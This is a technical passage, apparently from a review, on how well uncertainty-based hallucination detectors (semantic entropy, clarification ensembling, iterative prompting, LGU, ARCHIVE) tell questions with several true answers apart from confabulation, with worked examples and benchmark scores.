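Semantic entropy's score fell by between about a fifth and nearly half on ambiguous questions, but stayed well above zero. Iterative prompting did much worse, scoring 0.01 for Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA as a whole, so using its risk scores to choose which answers to withhold was about as good as choosing at random.

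Valid answers to the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" include 256, the total, and 21, the number of levels before the game stops getting harder. A detector based on semantic entropy gave a false alarm, estimating the risk of error at 73.8%. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues added an estimate of how ambiguous the question was, the predicted risk fell to almost zero.

Across AmbigQA, the same addition raised semantic entropy's score for Qwen3-14B from 0.42 to 0.51. But ambiguity is hard to predict. The estimates separated ambiguous from unambiguous AmbigQA questions with an AUROC of only 0.69 to 0.73, and training the estimator required questions already labeled for ambiguity. It gave the Pac-Man question a 0.53 probability of being ambiguous, compared with 0.44 for a question with one right answer, how many lines a sonnet has.

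How much a model's answers vary is a poor guide to whether a question is ambiguous. With Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of only 0.54. Answers to ambiguous questions therefore varied only slightly more than answers to the others, which fits models' tendency to commit to one reading.

### False alarms about people, and newer models

None of these studies reports how often a detector flags a correct answer about a person. Wang and colleagues come closest, but the averages above combine people with rivers, languages and other subjects.

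Their averages do set a minimum for false alarms across all the subjects. Suppose a detector flags every answer with a consistency below 70%. On questions with six right answers, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had an average consistency of 35.9%, so at most 35.9/70, or 51%, of its answers can have reached that threshold. But 61.7% of its answers were right, so at least 10% of all its answers were both right and flagged, which is about one in six of its right answers.

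The true rate is probably much higher, because the minimum assumes that every flagged answer had a consistency of zero and that every wrong answer was flagged. For questions with one right answer, the same calculation does not guarantee any false alarms.

A low score on biographical questions doesn't by itself show that a detector failed because several answers were valid. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about scientists that it often got wrong even when it could answer questions about the relevant facts separately. These questions did not test the effect of having several valid answers, yet SelfCheckGPT reached an AUROC of only 0.58, and other uncertainty measures went as low as 0.53. A checker with access to the scientists' full profiles reached 0.99, so the errors were easy to detect with outside evidence.

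*Rethinking Hallucinations* found a similar weakness in multiple-choice tests, where only one option is right. The detectors it examined mostly tracked whether a model gave the same answer when the form of the prompt changed, not whether the answer was correct.

The newest models in these comparisons of single-answer and multi-answer questions date from 2025, so it is uncertain how today's leading models would score. Today's models know more right answers than the older ones, which could make their answers vary more and cause more false alarms. But instruction training tends to narrow a model's answers, which would have the opposite effect. The narrowing may be stronger for names with several readings, since current models usually commit to one reading. There is less evidence either way for questions such as Franklin's occupation, where one person has several true answers. The models that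 Wang and colleagues tested had all been through instruction training, and their consistency still fell as the number of right answers grew.

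## Can follow-up questions tell several true answers from invention?

A detector that uses only the variation within one set of answers cannot distinguish Franklin's true occupations from guesses about an engraver's birthplace. One remedy is to ask the model follow-up questions. Researchers have tried asking about individual claims, specifying which meaning of a question is intended, and repeating the question with an earlier answer added to the prompt.

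### Checking a biography one claim at a time

Farquhar and colleagues ran into the problem of several true answers when they extended semantic entropy to whole biographies. The obvious approach was to have the model rewrite each sentence several times and compare the versions, but these could differ even when all were true. One might describe the person's family and another their profession, because the model was unsure which fact to mention next, not whether the facts were right.

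They therefore compared answers to specific questions instead of rewritten sentences:

1. A language model splits the biography into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. The model that wrote the biography answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. For each question, the program groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning, and computes the discrete semantic entropy of these four items.
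5. The average over the six questions is the claim's risk score.

Including the original claim helps reveal when the model has understood a question in a completely different sense. The grouping rule is looser than the one for short answers. The program groups two answers if at least one entails the other and they don't contradict each other, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" count as one answer. If more than half of the answers to a question contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the program sets the uncertainty to its maximum.

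To test the method, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, and judged 45 of the 150 claims in them to be false. The method had a higher AUROC than two alternatives. The first asked the model whether the claim was likely to be true. The second showed the model the newly drawn answers, asked ten times whether the claim was true, and counted the share of "yes" replies. The second alternative did slightly better than the method once the riskiest 20% of claims were set aside.

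The test has only 45 false and 105 true claims, so an AUROC of around 0.8 would have a margin of error of roughly 0.08 either way, even if the claims were independent, and claims about the same person probably aren't. A bigger limitation here is that the researchers picked people notable enough for a Wikipedia page but without extensive online biographies. This is a sensible way to find confabulations, but such people have fewer recorded occupations, awards and roles than famous people do, so we can learn little from the test about how the method would handle claims about Franklin.

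### The wording of the question decides the score

Suppose the biography contains the claim "Franklin was a printer", and one of the six questions is "What was Franklin's occupation?" The model answers "scientist", "diplomat" and "scientist". With the original claim, the four items form three groups with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The entropy is 1.04 nats, out of a maximum of 1.39 for four items, so the claim looks very doubtful even though it is true.

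The false claim "Franklin was a surgeon" would get the same score from this question, because the three answers support neither claim.

A question with only one right answer avoids the problem. If the biography has already mentioned Franklin's brother James, the question might be "What trade did Franklin learn from his brother?" If the model answers "printing" all three times, the answers agree with the claim and their entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues found that the generated questions were not always well targeted, and identified this as the main source of errors in the procedure.

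Asking for short answers adds to the difficulty, because a model limited to a few words has to choose among Franklin's careers. If it could answer "printer, scientist and diplomat", that answer would entail that he was a printer, and the looser grouping rule would group it with the answer "printer".

Averaging over six questions reduces the effect of a bad one, but it can also hide an invented detail. If two questions ask openly about Franklin's occupation and the other four are well targeted, the true claim scores 2 × 1.04/6, or 0.35. Now take the false claim "Franklin was apprenticed to his brother James in 1716" (the year was 1718). If only one question asks for the year and the model gives three other years, that question scores 1.39. If the other five score 0, the average is 0.23, and the false claim ranks as less likely to be invented than the true one.

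### Yes-or-no questions

The yes-or-no question "Was Franklin a printer?" has one right answer however many other careers he had, so it removes the variety that causes the detector's errors. If all three answers are "yes", the claim's score is 0.

The table compares the two kinds of question for a true and a false claim. In the first row, the model answers "scientist", "diplomat" and "scientist", as before.

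| Question | Score for "printer" (true) | Score for "surgeon" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| What was Franklin's occupation? | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Was Franklin a ...? The model answers correctly | 0 | 0.56 |
| Was Franklin a ...? The model agrees with whatever the question suggests | 0 | 0 |

A yes-or-no question separates true claims from invented ones if the model answers it correctly, but both pass if the model merely agrees. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), which has a model check its own draft with further questions, gives examples of such agreement. ChatGPT answered open questions about certain facts correctly but then confirmed false versions of them. In one case it agreed that Fumio Kishida, the former Japanese prime minister, was born on 27 July 1957, though the correct date is 29 July.

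That may be why Farquhar and colleagues, in their prompt for generating questions, told the model to avoid yes-or-no questions. In their comparison on biographies, both rival methods asked the model for a yes or a no and did worse overall, which is further evidence against relying on such checks alone. Models can also err in the opposite direction. GPT-3.5, for example, denied dates of birth that it had itself given.

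Entropy is also a poor way to score yes-or-no answers. If the model rejects the surgeon claim three times, the score is 0.56. If it rejects the claim twice and accepts it once, the four items split evenly and the score rises to 0.69. So the detector ranks a claim the model sometimes supports as riskier than one it always denies. Counting denials would rank them correctly.

### Clarifying the question before answering it

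A shared name calls for another kind of follow-up, one that supplies the detail missing from the question. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, start from questions such as "Who is the president of this country?" One clarification is that "this country" refers to the US, and others name different countries. The method works as follows:

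1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question.
2. The model under test answers the question several times with each clarification attached. The researchers drew ten answers at temperature 0.5.
3. The program groups the answers by meaning and works out how they divide under each clarification.
4. It averages these distributions and splits the entropy of the average into two parts.

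If X is the question, Y the answer and C the clarification, the split is

H(Y|X) = I(Y;C|X) + average of H(Y|X,C).

The left side is the total entropy. The last term is the average entropy that remains after the question is clarified. The mutual information I(Y;C|X) is the difference between them, and measures how much the answer depends on which clarification the model received. Hou and colleagues treat this difference as the aleatoric uncertainty caused by an ambiguous question.

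"When was George Bush born?" could refer to either of two American presidents. Suppose the clarifications are "George H. W. Bush" and "George W. Bush", with equal weight, and the model always answers 1924 for the first and 1946 for the second. The average distribution is half 1924 and half 1946, so the total entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The entropy is 0 under either clarification. The ambiguity in the name therefore accounts for all 0.69 nats, leaving none that would suggest guessing.

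Now suppose the model always gives the father's correct year of birth, 1924, but is evenly split between 1946 and 1948 for the son. The average distribution gives 1924 a share of 0.5 and the other two years 0.25 each, for a total entropy of 1.04 nats. The remaining entropy is the average of 0 and 0.69, which is 0.35. The split correctly assigns 0.69 nats to the shared name and 0.35 to the model's uncertainty about the son.

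The clarifications can also reveal a meaning that resampling alone misses, for example when a model always takes "George Bush" to mean the son.

Hou and colleagues tested this on 200 questions from AmbigQA, with GPT-3.5 as the model under test. They measured how well each method separated ambiguous from unambiguous questions:

| Method | AUROC for detecting ambiguity |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 |
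| Asking the model how sure it is that the question is ambiguous | 0.550 |
| Clarifications written by a further-trained Llama-3-8B | 0.671 |
| Clarifications written by GPT-4 | 0.717 |
| Clarifications supplied with the data set | 0.898 |

The last row shows that most of the difficulty lies in writing good clarifications. Some ambiguities in AmbigQA are apparent only to someone who has read one or more Wikipedia pages. On a second set, where the researchers made the ambiguity of the instructions explicit, the model's own clarifications reached 0.813.

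These scores are for detecting ambiguous questions, not wrong answers. To detect wrong answers, Hou and colleagues used the total entropy and had the model rephrase each question instead of clarifying it. This reached an AUROC of 0.723 on 200 real Google searches, compared with 0.638 for semantic entropy. The remaining entropy ought to reveal confabulation, but their main experiments do not test this.

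A badly chosen clarification could hide a confabulation. Suppose someone asks where an obscure engraver was born, and the clarifying model invents two engravers of that name, one from a Leeds family and one from a Hull family. The model under test may then always answer "Leeds" to one version and "Hull" to the other. The split would attribute all of the spread to a shared name, even though the model has no information about the engraver.

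### Why clarification does not help with Franklin

The question "What was Benjamin Franklin's occupation?" already identifies the man. Given a clarification such as "Benjamin Franklin, the American statesman born in Boston", the model can still answer "scientist", "diplomat", "printer" or "writer". The answers do not depend on the clarification, so the mutual information between the two is 0 and the clarification removes none of the entropy.

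| Question and model | Total entropy | Explained by the reading | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Bush's birth year, both readings known | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| George Bush's birth year, guessing about the son | 1.04 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Obscure engraver's birthplace, guessing | 1.28 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Franklin's occupation, all answers true | 1.28 | 0 | 1.28 |

The method gives the last two questions the same result, as semantic entropy does. Hou and colleagues state that the remaining entropy estimates what the model does not know only if an ambiguous question is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. That assumption fails for Franklin, whose many careers are another source.

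This is a serious limitation, because facets seem to cause detectors more trouble than readings do. Yang and colleagues found that multiple right answers lowered detection scores much more on MAQA's factual questions, which are clear, than on AmbigQA's ambiguous ones. They suggest that most AmbigQA questions call for a single answer once someone chooses a reading.

### A graded version of the split

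Hou and colleagues' method inherits a weakness from semantic entropy. It places two answers either in the same group or in different ones, so it can't capture how similar they are. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) replace the groups with degrees of similarity, in a method they call Spectral Uncertainty.

As before, GPT-4o writes up to ten clarifications, and the model under test answers each one ten times. Another program turns every answer into a numerical vector and calculates how similar each pair of answers is, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The similarities form a square table, or matrix. Dividing the matrix by the number of answers makes its eigenvalues add up to 1, like probabilities. Their entropy measures how varied the answers are.

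The calculation is simple for two answers with similarity s. The eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2.

| Similarity of two answers | Eigenvalues | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 |

To split the uncertainty, the program calculates this entropy for all the answers together, then for the answers to each clarification separately, and averages the separate results. This average is the epistemic part, which remains after clarification. Subtracting it from the entropy of all the answers gives the part due to how the question is read.

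Walha and colleagues illustrate the method with the question of who has won the most World Series in baseball. The answer is the New York Yankees if "who" means a team and Yogi Berra if it means a player. A model that always gives the matching answer for each meaning has no remaining uncertainty, so the method attributes all the variation in its answers to the ambiguity of the question.

Their tests used AmbigQA and the set of ambiguous instructions that Hou and colleagues had created. The table shows the AUROC for detecting ambiguity.

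| Test and model | Semantic entropy | Clarification ensembling | Spectral Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Phi-4 | 0.533 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| AmbigQA, LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.461 | 0.595 | 0.604 |
| Ambiguous instructions, Phi-4 | 0.606 | 0.717 | 0.864 |
| Ambiguous instructions, LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.559 | 0.697 | 0.860 |

The gains on instructions are large. On AmbigQA, the gain is 5.7 points for one model and 0.9 for the other, and with only 200 questions, the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. As in the earlier study, the main experiments use total uncertainty to predict wrong answers and don't test how well the epistemic part predicts them.

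Graded similarity should reduce false alarms from answers that differ only in detail, such as a year and a full date. But it could also make real conflicts look harmless. If the vectors for "born in 1902" and "born in 1903" have a similarity of 0.9, the entropy is only 0.20, although at least one answer is false. The method also doesn't help with Franklin, because clarifications leave his occupations as varied as before. It can also require up to 100 answers for a single question.

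### From an answer to a clarification and back

A looser idea of clarification does cover Franklin's occupations. Under the formal conditions in *What Is a Clarification?*, a valid clarification must have exactly one answer, and that answer must also be valid for the original question. Clarifications that lead to the same answer count as equivalent. Each valid answer therefore corresponds to exactly one class of equivalent clarifications, provided that at least one clarification exists for it.

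A follow-up question can meet these conditions even if the original question has only one meaning. For example, "What was Franklin's trade when he published the *Pennsylvania Gazette*?" has one answer, "printer", which is also a valid answer to the question about his occupation. This follow-up narrows the original question rather than clarifying it in the ordinary sense.

The paper uses this correspondence to find out which valid answers a particular model can give. Its method, CircleClar, goes from an answer to a clarification and back:

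1. The model lists all plausible answers to the question, several times over.
2. The program combines the lists and merges answers with the same meaning.
3. For each answer, the model writes a clarified question that should lead to it.
4. The model answers the clarified question several times.
5. The program keeps the answer if it comes back more often than any other and its share reaches a set threshold.

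In the paper's example, someone asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. If the model answers Sterling Holloway, it might add "the 1967 animated film" to the question and check whether it gives Holloway again. For Scarlett Johansson, it would add the 2016 film.

CircleClar recovered the set of answers better than every competing method in seven of twelve combinations of model and data set. The data sets covered factual questions and database queries. A chatbot can also use the number of answers CircleClar keeps to decide how to respond. It might reply when there is one, ask what the user means when there are several, and decline when there are none.

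The method can fail because the model sees its answer when it writes the clarification. Suppose it has guessed that the engraver was born in Leeds and asks itself, "In which city on the River Aire was the engraver born?" It may well reply "Leeds" every time. Similar questions could lead it to repeat guesses of Hull, York and Derby. Each clarification is invalid if the engraver was born elsewhere, but the program cannot check this without knowing the birthplace. The cycle removes guesses that the model fails to reproduce, but a guess could pass if its clarification gives the answer away.

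### Showing the model its own answers

In 2024, Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed another procedure, iterative prompting, which leaves the question unchanged and adds one of the model's earlier answers to the prompt. It aims to measure epistemic uncertainty on its own, so that a model is no longer penalized for giving several valid answers.

If a model has reliable information about Franklin's careers, a prompt saying he was a scientist should add nothing new, so the model should still name scientist, diplomat and printer about as often as before. A model with little information about where the engraver was born may instead treat "Leeds" in the prompt as evidence and repeat it.

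Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tested a similar idea on single tokens. "Vänern is the largest lake in ..." has essentially one continuation, so a model's uncertainty there is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge. Uncertainty after "Vänern is ..." can arise simply because many continuations are natural. They took several candidate tokens from a small model and, for each, built a prompt with the text, the candidate and then the text again. If the model strongly favoured one continuation with this prompt, they took that as a sign that its original uncertainty was epistemic.

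To check the results, they compared the small model with a much larger one from the same family. Where the larger model was confident, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. The repetition test did better than chance, which gives some support to the reasoning behind iterative prompting. The labels are imperfect because the larger model also lacks some knowledge, and the method wrongly counts those cases as aleatoric.

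Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, describe how iterative prompting works:

1. The model answers the question several times, and the program records each answer's probability.
2. For each answer, the program adds it to the prompt, asks again and records the probabilities of the new answers.
3. The program groups answers with the same meaning and adds up their probabilities.
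4. It calculates the mutual information between the first and the second answer.

Let p(a) be the probability that the first answer is a, and p(b|a) the probability that the second is b after the model has seen a. The probability of the pair is p(a, b) = p(a) p(b|a). The overall probability of b as the second answer is q(b) = Σ p(a) p(b|a), summed over the first answers. The measure is then

I = Σ p(a, b) ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) q(b))],

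summed over all pairs. Small constants added above and below the line can prevent division by zero. The result is 0 when the second answer does not depend on the first, and it grows with the dependence.

Suppose that a model names two of Franklin's occupations, "scientist" and "diplomat", equally often, and that seeing one of them changes nothing. All four pairs have a probability of 0.25, so the mutual information is 0, although the semantic entropy is 0.69. Another model wavers evenly between Leeds and Hull but repeats whichever town it has just seen 90% of the time. The two matching pairs have a probability of 0.45 each and the other two 0.05 each, which gives

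I = 0.9 ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.05/0.25) = 0.37.

In this ideal case the measure separates the two models, which semantic entropy cannot do.

### Knowing models are swayed too

The measure assumes that only missing knowledge makes a model sensitive to its earlier answers. A model that can correctly list Franklin's careers might still repeat "scientist" because the word is already in the prompt. It might also name a different occupation, as a person asked the same question twice may assume that the asker wants another answer.

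| Model with two equally common answers | How often it repeats the answer it was shown | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Knows both occupations, ignores the prompt | 50% | 0 |
| Knows both occupations, tends to repeat | 90% | 0.37 |
| Knows both occupations, tends to switch | 10% | 0.37 |
| Guesses between two towns, tends to repeat | 90% | 0.37 |
| Guesses between two towns, ignores the prompt | 50% | 0 |

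Mutual information measures dependence in either direction, so a model that avoids repeating an answer raises the score exactly as much as one that copies it. The non-identifiability result of Tomov and colleagues does not apply directly, because the detector now has more than one distribution to work with. But the added distributions only show how the model's answers change with its prompt, and they can change in the same way whether or not the model has the relevant knowledge.

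Ahdritz and colleagues cite experiments in which models changed their predictions to fit new information in the prompt even when it conflicted with what they had learned. Larger models did so more readily. If the same holds for a model's own answers, iterative prompting could become less reliable as models grow.

*Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness* (2024) comes close to a direct test. When the researchers repeatedly asked a model "Are you sure?", it often apologised for an error, whether or not it had made one, and then tended to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Iterative prompting may have a weaker effect, because it only puts the answer back in the prompt and doesn't challenge it as that question does.

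Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* that models often fall back on what they learned in training when a supplied text contradicts it. For questions about a given document, they regard this as a fault and use a model's reliance on the text as one sign that its answer can be trusted. Under iterative prompting, however, copying from the prompt is a warning sign, so a chatbot trained to follow retrieved documents closely might look ignorant simply because it does what it was trained to do.

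Tests by other groups have been discouraging. Sharma and David adapted the method to computer programs, which they grouped by behaviour instead of wording. On easy problems, they measured the correlation between the uncertainty of GPT-3.5's programs and the share of tests that its top program passed. This correlation should be strongly negative if the uncertainty score is useful. It was −0.22 for iterative prompting and −0.56 for an entropy-based score. They suspect that the method helped little because their problems were unambiguous, which left no aleatoric uncertainty to remove.

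The method's scores were close to chance on questions with several valid answers, even though these should suit it better. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also found it weak on TriviaQA, where most questions have one right answer. Its prediction rejection ratio there with Qwen3-14B was 0.20, compared with 0.64 for semantic entropy. Tomov and colleagues saw no such gap on TriviaQA, so the model or the set-up probably matters.

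Showing the model an answer it did not give might improve the test. A model that has learned about Franklin's careers should be less likely to accept "surgeon" than "printer", whereas one that is inventing details about the engraver is unlikely to treat "Bristol" differently from "Leeds". Comparing the model's responses to the two answers might help to separate ignorance from a general tendency to copy, though the test would still fail on a model that copies everything.

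## Can a detector check whether the answers contradict each other?

Semantic entropy uses its entailment model only to check whether two answers entail each other. Two methods from 2026 also use one-way entailments and contradictions. Logical Graph Uncertainty, from July, adjusts the risk score according to which answers entail or contradict others. ARCHIVE, from August, uses contradictions to test whether a question is ambiguous.

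Contradictions can separate guesses about the engraver's birthplace from Franklin's true occupations, but not his true occupations from invented ones.

### Pooling answers that differ in detail

Logical Graph Uncertainty (LGU), the method in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, starts with the same groups as semantic entropy and then checks for one-way entailments between them, such as from "1 October 1998" to "1998". The roots are the groups that no other group entails, so they contain the most specific answers the model gave.

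Each root collects the probability of every group it entails. If P(c) is the probability of group c, the mass of a root r is

m(r) = Σ P(c), summed over r itself and all the groups that r entails.

A general answer can support several roots, and each of them then receives its full probability. The masses may therefore add up to more than 1, so the program divides each by their total to get p(r). The pooled entropy is

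H = −Σ p(r) log p(r), summed over the roots.

This fixes the false alarm about BSkyB's digital service. The full date is the only root, so it receives all the probability and the entropy falls from 0.64 nats to 0.

Pooling also preserves real conflicts that a looser grouping rule might hide. Suppose a model answers "1998" twice, "1 October 1998" twice and "3 March 1998" once. Both full dates are roots, with masses of 0.8 and 0.6. Dividing by their total gives 0.57 and 0.43, and the pooled entropy is 0.68.

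Pooling does not help with answers that are compatible but do not entail each other, such as "scientist" and "diplomat". Under the researchers' formulas, several specific years that all imply "in the 1920s" are separate roots, because no year entails another. The researchers mistakenly write that these years collapse onto a single root.

### Multiplying by the contradictions

The program next checks every pair of roots for a contradiction. It counts a pair if the entailment model finds a contradiction in either direction. The contradiction density is

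D = contradicting pairs of roots / all pairs of roots,

or 0 if there is only one root. The final score is

LGU = (1 + D) × H.

The two conflicting dates have a density of 1, which doubles their pooled entropy to 1.37. Their semantic entropy is 1.05.

The researchers multiply instead of adding so that contradictions matter only to the extent that the model's answers vary. If a model gives one town 99% of the time and a rival town 1%, the entropy is 0.06 and the density is 1. Adding would give a high score of 1.06, while multiplying gives only 0.11.

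The table applies LGU to ten sampled answers, assuming that the entailment model labels every pair correctly.

| Answers | Split | Semantic entropy | Density, D | LGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four true occupations of Franklin | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Four rival birthplaces | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | 1 | 2.56 |
| Two rival birthplaces | 7, 3 | 0.61 | 1 | 1.22 |
| Three rival birthplaces | 4, 3, 3 | 1.09 | 1 | 2.18 |
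| Ten different true occupations | 1 each | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |

When the answers split 4, 3, 2, 1, LGU separates the engraver's four birthplaces from Franklin's four occupations, which semantic entropy cannot do. An LGU threshold of 2 nats flags the birthplaces and passes the occupations.

The separation does not always hold. Ten birthplaces split 7 to 3 between two towns score 1.22, below the 1.28 for Franklin's occupations, although at least three of the birthplaces are false and all the occupations are true. Contradictions can at most double the score, while the entropy grows with the number of different answers, so ten different true occupations score higher than guesses spread over three towns.

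Multiplying H by D alone would give every set of compatible answers a score of 0, so Franklin's occupations would never cause a false alarm. The researchers deliberately require LGU to equal the pooled entropy when no answers contradict each other. This leaves some false alarms, but LGU can still flag made-up answers that happen to be compatible.

### Gains on ordinary question sets

The researchers tested LGU on eight open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using four sets of questions: TriviaQA, SQuAD, the biomedical set BioASQ, and Natural Questions, which comes from real Google searches. The table gives the AUROC for Falcon-7b-instruct, which showed the largest gain, and for Qwen3-32B, the largest model. KLE stands for Kernel Language Entropy.

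| Question set | Falcon: semantic entropy | Falcon: KLE | Falcon: LGU | Qwen: semantic entropy | Qwen: KLE | Qwen: LGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.824 | 0.840 | 0.849 | 0.866 | 0.870 | 0.862 |
| SQuAD | 0.667 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.752 | 0.743 |
| BioASQ | 0.678 | 0.718 | 0.726 | 0.721 | 0.762 | 0.783 |
| Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.732 | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.785 | 0.796 |

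The largest gain over semantic entropy is 7.1 points, for Falcon on Natural Questions. Each method's score there has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points, but both methods scored the same model on the same questions, so the gain is probably more certain than those margins suggest.

LGU does slightly worse than semantic entropy in a few of the results, such as Qwen's on TriviaQA, although the researchers state that it never does worse. It is only slightly better than Kernel Language Entropy. Their average AUROC ranks across all models and question sets were 1.54 and 1.63, with semantic entropy well behind at 3.08.

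When the detectors had only the text of the answers, as they would with a chat model that doesn't provide token probabilities, a version of Kernel Language Entropy had the higher AUROC in 29 of 32 combinations of model and question set.

Averaged over the models, one-way entailments appeared among the answers to 64% of TriviaQA questions and 93% of SQuAD questions. LGU's advantage over semantic entropy tended to be larger where such questions were more common, with a correlation of 0.57.

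The researchers also ran the pooled entropy without the contradiction factor, which makes it possible to see where the gains come from.

| Model and question set | Semantic entropy | Pooled entropy only | LGU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7b-instruct, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.714 |
| Llama-3-8B, BioASQ | 0.778 | 0.817 | 0.814 |

Pooling accounted for most of Falcon's gain on Natural Questions, while the contradiction factor accounted for nearly all of Llama's gain on SQuAD. On BioASQ, the contradiction factor slightly lowered Llama's score.

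These tests give little evidence about false alarms on questions like the one about Franklin. The four sets consist mostly of questions with one expected answer, and the researchers did not test LGU on AmbigQA or MAQA. They present the method as a remedy for questions with several compatible answers, but the improvement in detection they measured is mainly on ordinary trivia and search questions.

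### Conflict as a sign of ambiguity

LGU treats a contradiction as a sign of error, but Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, treat it as a sign that the question has more than one reading. They call a question ambiguous if two of its valid answers cannot both be true under a single reading.

"What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous by this definition, because Tbilisi is the capital of the country and Atlanta is the capital of the American state. "Where is the Colosseum?" is not ambiguous, although "Rome", "Italy" and "Europe" are all right answers. A detector that measures only variety would treat both questions alike and might trigger a needless request for clarification about the Colosseum.

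Lee and colleagues divide questions into four classes that do not overlap:

| Class | Example | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Surface-detectable ambiguity | "what is the", "who sings this" | They conflict, depending on how one completes or repairs the question |
| Knowledge-dependent ambiguity | What is the capital of Georgia? | They conflict, but seeing this takes knowledge of the world |
| Closed unambiguity | Where is the Colosseum? | One fact or a limited set of compatible answers |
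| Open unambiguity | How should I organize my desk? | Compatible answers without a fixed limit |

Franklin's occupation would presumably belong to the closed class, since his careers form a limited set and are all compatible with one another. Michael Jordan's year of birth would be a case of knowledge-dependent ambiguity.

### How ARCHIVE classifies a question

ARCHIVE is a program that assigns questions to these classes. It works in five steps:

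1. A small classifier examines the wording of the question. If the wording is broken or incomplete, the program reports surface-detectable ambiguity and stops, without using a large language model.
2. Otherwise, a language model receives the question five times, with an instruction to list all plausible answers as short statements. The program keeps the ten most frequent distinct answers. If there are fewer than ten, it fills the gaps with duplicates.
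3. An entailment model compares every answer with every other, in both directions. For each comparison, it gives the probabilities of entailment, neutrality and contradiction. The result is a 10 × 10 grid with three numbers in each cell.
4. The program adjusts the three probabilities to suit the question.
5. A small neural network assigns the question to one of the three remaining classes, using the grid and a numerical representation of the question's text.

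The adjustment in step 4 raises each probability to a power between 0 and 2, then rescales the three results to add up to 1. The program learns to choose a power for each relation from the question's text. If a cell has probabilities of 0.2 for entailment, 0.3 for neutrality and 0.5 for contradiction, a power of 2 for contradiction and 1 for the others changes them to 0.27, 0.40 and 0.33. Lee and colleagues write that a power below 1 suppresses a relation, but in their formula it strengthens the relation, because raising a probability to a power below 1 makes it larger.

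Much of the information in the grid is in where the contradictions appear. In the Georgia example, five of the ten answers name Atlanta and five name Tbilisi. If every label were correct, 50 of the 90 cells that compare two different answers would be contradictions. The answers about the Colosseum mostly entail each other or are neutral, and the tips for organizing a desk are nearly all neutral.

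### Training with planted false answers

An invented answer could make a clear question look ambiguous, so Lee and colleagues trained ARCHIVE to give the same classification whether or not the list contains a false answer.

For each training question, they replaced one of the duplicates with a plausible but false statement. For example, The Simpsons first appeared on television in April 1987 as an animated short and on 17 December 1989 as a half-hour show. The false statement dates the half-hour show's debut to 17 December 1990.

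If p is the network's distribution over the three classes for the original list and p′ is its distribution for the altered list, the training minimises

classification error + KL(p′‖p).

The second term is zero when the planted answer changes nothing. A single false answer can contradict at most nine others, and those contradictions all fall in one row and one column of the grid. Contradictions between real readings are spread over many rows and columns, and the network can learn to tell the two patterns apart.

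This training makes ARCHIVE a detector of ambiguity rather than confabulation. ARCHIVE is trained to ignore a single false answer among true ones, which a confabulation detector should catch. If a model usually gave the right date for the Simpsons but occasionally invented one, ARCHIVE would ideally not flag the invented date.

ARCHIVE could also go wrong when every answer in the list is a guess. If a model listed Leeds, Hull, York and Derby as an engraver's birthplace, the contradictions would cover most of the grid, as they do for Georgia, and ARCHIVE would probably call the question ambiguous. Its definition of ambiguity concerns valid answers, but it has only the answers a language model produced and cannot check them. A chatbot that relied on the label might ask which engraver the user meant, even though the problem is that the model lacks the answer.

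### ARCHIVE's scores

Lee and colleagues trained and tested ARCHIVE on QuireQA, a set of 4,703 questions that they labelled according to their definition. The table shows results for 218 factual test questions, which Qwen2.5-14B answered without supporting documents. F1, scored out of 100, combines precision (of the questions given a label, the share that should have it) and recall (of the questions that should have the label, the share that were given it).

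| Method | F1, ambiguous | F1, unambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| ARCHIVE | 61.3 | 85.7 |
| Entropy of the sampled answers | 49.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of the most frequent answer | 49.7 | 0.0 |
| Entropy of simulated replies to a clarifying question | 48.7 | 15.9 |
| Telling the model that it may call a question ambiguous | 45.3 | 69.2 |
| Having the model answer first, then judge ambiguity | 34.5 | 72.4 |

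Entropy's score of 49.7 means very little, because a program that calls every question ambiguous would score about the same. If about a third of the questions are ambiguous, that program has a recall of 100% and a precision of 33%, which gives an F1 of 50. Its F1 on unambiguous questions is 0. The method based on the most frequent answer has almost exactly these scores, and entropy's scores are barely different.

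The comparison may also somewhat understate how well entropy can perform. The prompt asked for all plausible responses at once, and Lee and colleagues describe no step that groups these responses by meaning, as semantic entropy does. But semantic entropy was close to chance at detecting ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, so grouping would probably not have helped much.

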